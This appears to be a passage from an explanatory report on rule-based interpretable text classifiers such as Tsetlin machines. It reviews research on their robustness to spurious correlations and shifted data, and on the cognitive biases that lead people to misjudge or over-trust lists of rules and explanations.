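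*Robust Interpretable Text Classification against Spurious Correlations Using AND-rules with Negation* (Yadav, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a Tsetlin machine could avoid such words. It used film reviews that crowd workers had edited as little as possible to reverse the opinion, for instance by changing "boring" to "fascinating". The names and plot details stay the same, so a model that relies on them will get the edited review wrong. The models in the table were trained on 1,707 original reviews and tested on 488 originals and their 488 edited versions.

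| Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| Support vector machine | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Bi-LSTM (a neural network) | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| ELMo (pretrained on other text) | 81.9% | 66.7% |
| Tsetlin machine, s = 2 | 85.7% | 73.6% |
| BERT (pretrained on other text) | 87.4% | 82.2% |

The Tsetlin machine's averages were slightly lower, at 84.3% and 72.1%. It lost less than every other model except BERT, which did best on both tests.

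Yadav and colleagues credit the low specificity setting. At s = 2, clauses have few literals, and most of them are negated, because most words are missing from any one review. A clause for bad reviews might require that "friendly", "good" and "like" be absent. That clause stops firing when an editor adds one of those words, while a clause that requires "ending" and "credits" keeps firing. Average accuracy on the edited reviews fell steadily as s rose, from 72.1% at s = 2 to 54.3% at s = 50.

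The trend is clear, but its cause is less certain. The comparison across settings doesn't report accuracy on the original reviews, so the models with high s may have been worse overall. Changing s also alters both the length of clauses and the share of negations. The researchers chose s = 2 because it did best on the edited reviews, which slightly inflates the final score. The machine also used GloVe, a table of related words built from other text.

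The kind of training data mattered about as much as s. When trained on about 19,000 original reviews, the machine reached a best accuracy of 73.8% on edited reviews, almost the same as with 1,707. When trained on 1,707 originals and their 1,707 edited versions, it reached 91.2%, and the support vector machine's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 87.3%. The edited reviews broke the misleading correlations that additional original reviews had left in place.

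Lowering s made the word lists more sensible. Yadav and colleagues counted 20 of the top 50 words for bad reviews as spurious at s = 20, and 11 at s = 2. But "horror" was still the second-strongest word for a bad review, and "romantic" was the strongest for a good one. Both words name genres, and either genre can include good and bad films.

### Rules on changed data

A pattern that depends on circumstances can fail when they change. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates an extreme case with a numerical predictor instead of rules. One feature rose with the outcome during training but fell as the outcome rose during testing. The predictor's squared error became about 18 times as large, no matter how many training examples it had.

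Recent tests of rule models used milder changes. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) trained neural networks, and rule sets evolved to imitate them, on patients whose measurements all lay in the middle of the range, then tested both on patients with extreme values. The results are for the middle 80% of the data, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Network: middle, extreme | Rules: middle, extreme |
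| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 100%, 75.9% | 94.7%, 90.9% |
| Heart disease | 88.8%, 77.7% | 90.0%, 82.9% |
| Diabetes | 74.9%, 69.2% | 72.0%, 70.0% |

The rules lost less each time. Shorter rule sets held up just as well. For breast cancer, rule sets with an average of 1.5 conditions scored 92.5% on the extreme cases, while those with 39 conditions scored 90.9%. Kodavanti and colleagues think rules capture the underlying principles. A simpler explanation is that a rule such as "above 30" gives the same answer at 40 and at 400, which is a sensible guess when risk keeps rising. However, when training used the middle 95%, the network beat the rules on the extreme cases for both breast cancer and diabetes.

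None of this tests what happens when an association reverses. If hospitals stopped sending asthma patients to intensive care, the asthma rule would fail no matter how short it was.

Comparing several settings can reveal some fragile patterns in advance. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) points out that common importance scores use data from a single environment, and instead measures how much a model's sensitivity to each feature varies between environments. The equivalent for a listing is to print each clause's precision for each hospital or year. A clause that contains a local doctor's name would stand out. The asthma rule probably wouldn't, because any hospital that treats asthma patients with pneumonia as urgent cases would produce the same pattern.

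## How do readers misjudge lists of rules?

A reader can fully understand a clause and still trust it too much or too little. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) therefore separates comprehensibility from plausibility. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. A model that always gives the same answer is easy to apply, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation.

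The examples include rules for predicting which cities have a high quality of living. People gave a high rating to "many events take place" and a low one to "at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000". Both rules separated the cities well, and anyone with the figures could apply either.

How simple or plausible a clause seems doesn't show how often it is right or whether the model would work as well without it. In the allergy model, C4 ("not infection") is the easiest clause to apply but an odd rule for allergies, while C3 ("rash AND reaction AND not fever") sounds like something a doctor might say.

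### Are shorter rules more convincing?

Designers of rule learners usually assume that people prefer short rules. The earlier evidence that Fürnkranz and colleagues review is mixed, partly because some researchers measured how well people understood the rules and others measured whether people accepted them. In one experiment on comprehension, people answered more slowly and less accurately with larger models. In a study of acceptance, medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree because they found them too short.

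To test acceptance directly, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people 158 pairs of learned rules and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, which rule in each pair was more plausible. In a typical pair, one rule was longer, but both were about equally precise and general. One pair compared "if the odour is anise, the mushroom is edible" with a rule that required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Participants knew enough about the topics to understand the rules, but not enough to tell reliably which were true. Across five experiments, 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada gave 2,958 judgments.

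The table shows how strongly preference correlated with rule length, measured by Kendall's tau. A value of 0 means no relationship, and positive values mean people preferred the longer rule.

| Topic | Pairs | Judgments | Tau, first experiment | Tau after a test on "and" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
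| Traffic deaths by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | not reported |

People preferred longer rules on two topics and shorter rules on none. The mushroom result is the strongest but comes from only ten pairs. The analysis also treats 25 judgments of the same pair as separate data points, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

#### The conjunction fallacy

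One possible explanation is the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated in 1983. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most participants (85%) chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The usual explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance, and the longer description resembles Linda more.

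The parallel with rules is imperfect because the extra detail in the Linda problem belongs to the event whose probability people are judging, while in a rule it belongs to the condition. A longer condition can make the outcome more probable, so it is not a fallacy to expect C3 to be more precise than C2 ("reaction"). It would be a mistake, though, to think that C3 applies to more notes or that each of its extra literals must improve its precision.

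People can make the first of these mistakes by misreading "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means that he invited both groups, not only the colleagues who are also friends. In an experiment that Kliegr and colleagues describe, about a quarter of participants understood "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" in this wider sense. Someone who read C1 ("rash AND penicillin") this way would expect it to fire on every note with either word, and would think that each added literal makes a clause match more notes.

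Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people prefer longer rules because they misread "and". They gave a second group extra quiz questions, in which one rule had conditions that could never be true together. The share who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for rules about cities and from 13% to 44% for rules about mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but only weakened for mushrooms. Misreading "and" therefore probably explains some of the preference. The harder quiz may also have selected more careful people, who might have judged the rules differently anyway.

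#### One convincing condition

Another experiment asked people to rate how relevant single conditions or features were to the outcome. For cities, preference for a rule rose with the rating of its most relevant condition (tau 0.31) and with the average rating (0.29). For mushrooms, it rose with the rating of the most relevant feature (0.27) but fell slightly as the average rose (−0.11). One convincing condition can apparently be enough to make people prefer a rule, and a longer rule is more likely to include one.

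None of this shows what experts would prefer. Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no expert users and that the results may depend on the topics. In an older study they cite, 100 students found larger models more understandable when they were expected to know the topic, and smaller models more understandable when they weren't. A doctor reading the allergy clauses might therefore react differently from the crowd workers.

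### High precision on few cases

Kliegr and colleagues review twenty cognitive biases that could affect how people read rules. They introduce the subject with two invented rules about films:

- If a film is from 2006 and in English, its rating is good (confidence 80%, support 10%).
- If a film is from 2006 and John Smith directed it, its rating is good (confidence 90%, support 1%).

Confidence is another name for precision, and support is the share of the data behind the rule. The second rule looks better, but it has a tenth of the evidence. Kliegr and colleagues recommend rewriting the first rule with counts, so that it says 100 films match and 80 of them have a good rating. Written the same way, the second rule would be right on 9 films out of 10, and ten films are too few to show that it is more precise than the first.

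Psychologists call the underlying error insensitivity to sample size. In a well-known test, people judge whether a large or a small hospital records more days when over 60% of newborns are boys. The small hospital does, because percentages vary more with fewer births, but only 22% of participants chose it. Statistical training may not prevent such errors, since psychologists who knew statistics have made them too.

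People are most overconfident when evidence is strong but scarce, as it is for the rules at the top of an unfiltered precision list. Percentages may make this worse, because people tend to judge a sample by its share of the population. As a result, 10% of a small dataset can seem more reliable than 1% of a far larger one, even if the 1% contains more cases.

Counts are a sensible remedy, and in psychological experiments people make fewer errors with them than with probabilities. But the crowdsourcing study suggests that printing them isn't enough. In its third experiment, participants saw how many films each rule matched, how many it got right, and the resulting percentage. One pair of rules predicted bad ratings:

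| Condition | Films matched | Correct | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English-language | 995 | 518 | 52% |
| English-language AND released in 2010 | 55 | 29 | 53% |

When people saw these figures, they tended to prefer the more precise rule (tau 0.24, compared with 0.00 without the figures). The amount of evidence made no detectable difference (−0.08 with figures, −0.07 without). The display included both counts and percentages, so people might use counts better if they saw only counts.

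Readers can also confuse a probability with its inverse. Kliegr and colleagues cite an experiment in which about half the participants mostly gave the inverse of the probability they were asked for. For C1, this would mean confusing precision with recall. Printing "38 of the 40 notes it fires on" beside "38 of the 200 allergy notes" makes the difference easier to see, though the researchers did not test this wording.

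### Order, repetition and familiar words

People tend to give too much weight to what they read first. In one shopping experiment, 48% of participants said they would buy a product when its description came before the price, and 22% when the price came first. Kliegr and colleagues expect readers to give too much weight to the first rules in a list in the same way. This is a problem for the allergy listing because the first rule is C3 when sorted by precision and C4 when sorted by coverage, and neither is very useful.

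They recommend putting the strongest rules first but admit that nobody knows which measure of strength would work best. Another option is random reordering, which removed the order effect when applied to some of the documents in a search tool for health information. Shuffling would be safe for a Tsetlin machine's clauses but not for a decision list's rules.

Repetition makes statements more believable, whether they are true or false. A list with a dozen near-copies of one clause could therefore be more convincing than a list that gives the pattern once, even though it contains no more evidence. Kliegr and colleagues suggest grouping similar rules and showing how much the examples they cover overlap.

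Readers may also prefer clauses that contain familiar words. When people compare the populations of two cities and recognize only one, they usually guess that the one they recognize is larger. This often works because large cities appear in the news more. But recognizing the word "penicillin" is a poor reason to prefer a clause that contains it to one with an unfamiliar drug name. Fürnkranz and colleagues looked for this effect by measuring how central each condition's topic was in Wikipedia's network of links. They found no statistically significant relationship between centrality and preference, perhaps because links are a crude measure of what people recognize.

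An irrelevant condition, such as "not fever" in C3, could make a rule more or less convincing. People often consider a medical test worthwhile even when no result could change the treatment, which suggests that they might welcome irrelevant conditions as extra information. But in a study of forensic evidence, participants who saw weak evidence of guilt became less convinced that the accused was guilty, so an irrelevant condition could also make a rule less convincing. The review does not establish which effect is stronger for rules.

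This uncertainty applies to most of the twenty biases. Kliegr and colleagues say that the evidence comes from psychology, with very little from tests on machine learning output, and that they inferred most links to rules from their own experience in the field. They also warn that the proposed remedies need further testing. Neglect of sample size has better support than most of the biases because their crowdsourcing study found it with learned rules.

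### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Whether a rule improves people's decisions matters more than whether they like it. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked healthy volunteers to imagine having type 1 diabetes and to choose insulin doses with a program's advice. Some saw a rule explaining the advice. For example, they might read that the program advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Others saw similar past cases or no explanation.

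The researchers had expected rules to improve understanding without being very persuasive, because a rule gives little reason to think the advice is correct. Rules did slightly help people predict what the program would do. But rules and examples both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest this is because each explanation covered a single decision and left out the reasoning behind the system as a whole. A list of clauses is meant to provide more of that reasoning, but this experiment didn't test one.

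Studies of explanations in ordinary language have found similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations were useful overall, but the study found no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

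The quality of an explanation may have little effect on how much an AI system's verdict persuades people. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), an AI system judged health-related statements, and its verdicts changed people's beliefs as much with a bad explanation as with none. More plausible explanations were somewhat more persuasive, but receiving any AI advice had a much larger effect. *How do I fool you?* (2019) reports an experiment in which misleading explanations manipulated even domain experts' trust in an opaque model.

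#### The "trust junk" experiment

An explanation can mislead even if everything in it is accurate. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately unfair model of who passes the American bar exam. It predicted that Black men would fail and that everyone else would pass. Its 93.7% accuracy sounds impressive to a reader who doesn't know that predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

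Each of the 83 participants judged whether eight candidates would pass. For each candidate, all participants saw a profile, the model's prediction and a note about where the model came from. One group also saw accuracy statistics. Another saw these plus charts of the candidate's scores and three similar candidates, with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions.

| Measure | Most material | Less material |
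| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Model's errors that participants followed | 89.3% | 75.3% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (score) | 34.2 | 26.4 |

The right-hand column combines the other two groups. Trust was also higher among people who saw the most material than among those who saw the least (25.3 against 16.8). Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group fully worked out how the model made its predictions. Ratings of gender bias and overall ethics did not differ significantly between the groups.

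The groups were small, and the amount of material varied with its type, so Correll and colleagues can't say which part was most persuasive. The experiment also left out the most useful explanation, the single rule "Black AND male", which describes the whole model. A reader who saw it would probably have recognized the discrimination at once. A list of clauses could still reassure readers without telling them how the model treats people if it came with an accuracy figure but no baseline, or if it showed only a dozen harmless-looking clauses from a model with thousands.

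### Which display choices have researchers tested?

In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed decision sets, whose rules are unordered, and compared them with decision lists, whose rules are ordered. People answered questions about a decision set 17% more accurately and 22% faster than questions about a decision list. The descriptions of the classes they wrote from decision sets were three times as accurate and used 74% fewer words. The decision sets could also have fewer and shorter rules, so order may not explain the whole difference.

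People described both formats in much the same way, as a set of separate conditions. This is wrong for a decision list, and readers may well make a similar mistake with the clauses of a Tsetlin machine.

Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, varied only the appearance of a set of rules. In their study, 338 people answered questions about 18 rules with eight features, presented as rules about minerals so that medical knowledge wouldn't help. The standard version showed each rule as a line of text, while the others gave every feature its own column. Columns shortened the time for one type of question by about 19 seconds, from just over 40 seconds, and for a second type by between 7 and 11 seconds. Accuracy was already high and barely changed. Replacing the text in the columns with graphics made little further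 difference on the first type of question and took a few more seconds off the second.

The allergy model looks like this in columns:

| Clause | rash | penicillin | reaction | fever | infection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1, for | present | present | | | |
| C2, for | | | present | | |
| C3, for | present | | present | absent | |
| C4, for | | | | | absent |
| N1, against | | | | present | present |
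| N2, against | absent | | absent | | |

The last column shows that C4 and N1 can never fire together. This layout suits a short list whose clauses share words, but a dozen clauses with no words in common would produce a wide, mostly empty table.

The choice between rules and other formats may matter less. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, had 213 people adjust the settings of a virtual egg cooker with the help of a rule list, a bar chart or a short text. All three formats improved performance over no explanation by about the same amount. Unlike typical readers of a classifier's clauses, however, the participants were looking for good settings and learned after each attempt how well they had done.

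In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), people answered more accurately and quickly with a more compact type of rule set than with competing rule models. In an experiment by Lage and colleagues, cited in Kliegr and colleagues' review, people also took longer to process more complex rules. Participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want from explanations, asked for shorter rules or only the rules relevant to their own case. Based on these requests, *EUCA* recommends highlighting the clauses that apply to the current case, though what people ask for may differ from what helps them.

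Many other choices are only recommendations. Yuan and colleagues deliberately kept the order of rules and features fixed, so their experiment can't show which order is best. In their review, Kliegr and colleagues suggest grouping similar rules, printing intervals, marking the most predictive conditions and replacing "and" with "and also". All are reasonable ideas, but these studies did not test them.

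Kliegr and colleagues advise against negated conditions where possible, because negation slows reasoning and people sometimes forget the "not". This may be their most important recommendation for Tsetlin machines, but it is also the least tested. Their evidence comes from general psychology and neurolinguistics, so they call for experiments on this. Clauses learned from text often consist mostly of negations, so removing them is rarely practical. A reader who forgot the "not" in C4 would take "infection" as a sign of an allergy, although the word makes an allergy less likely.
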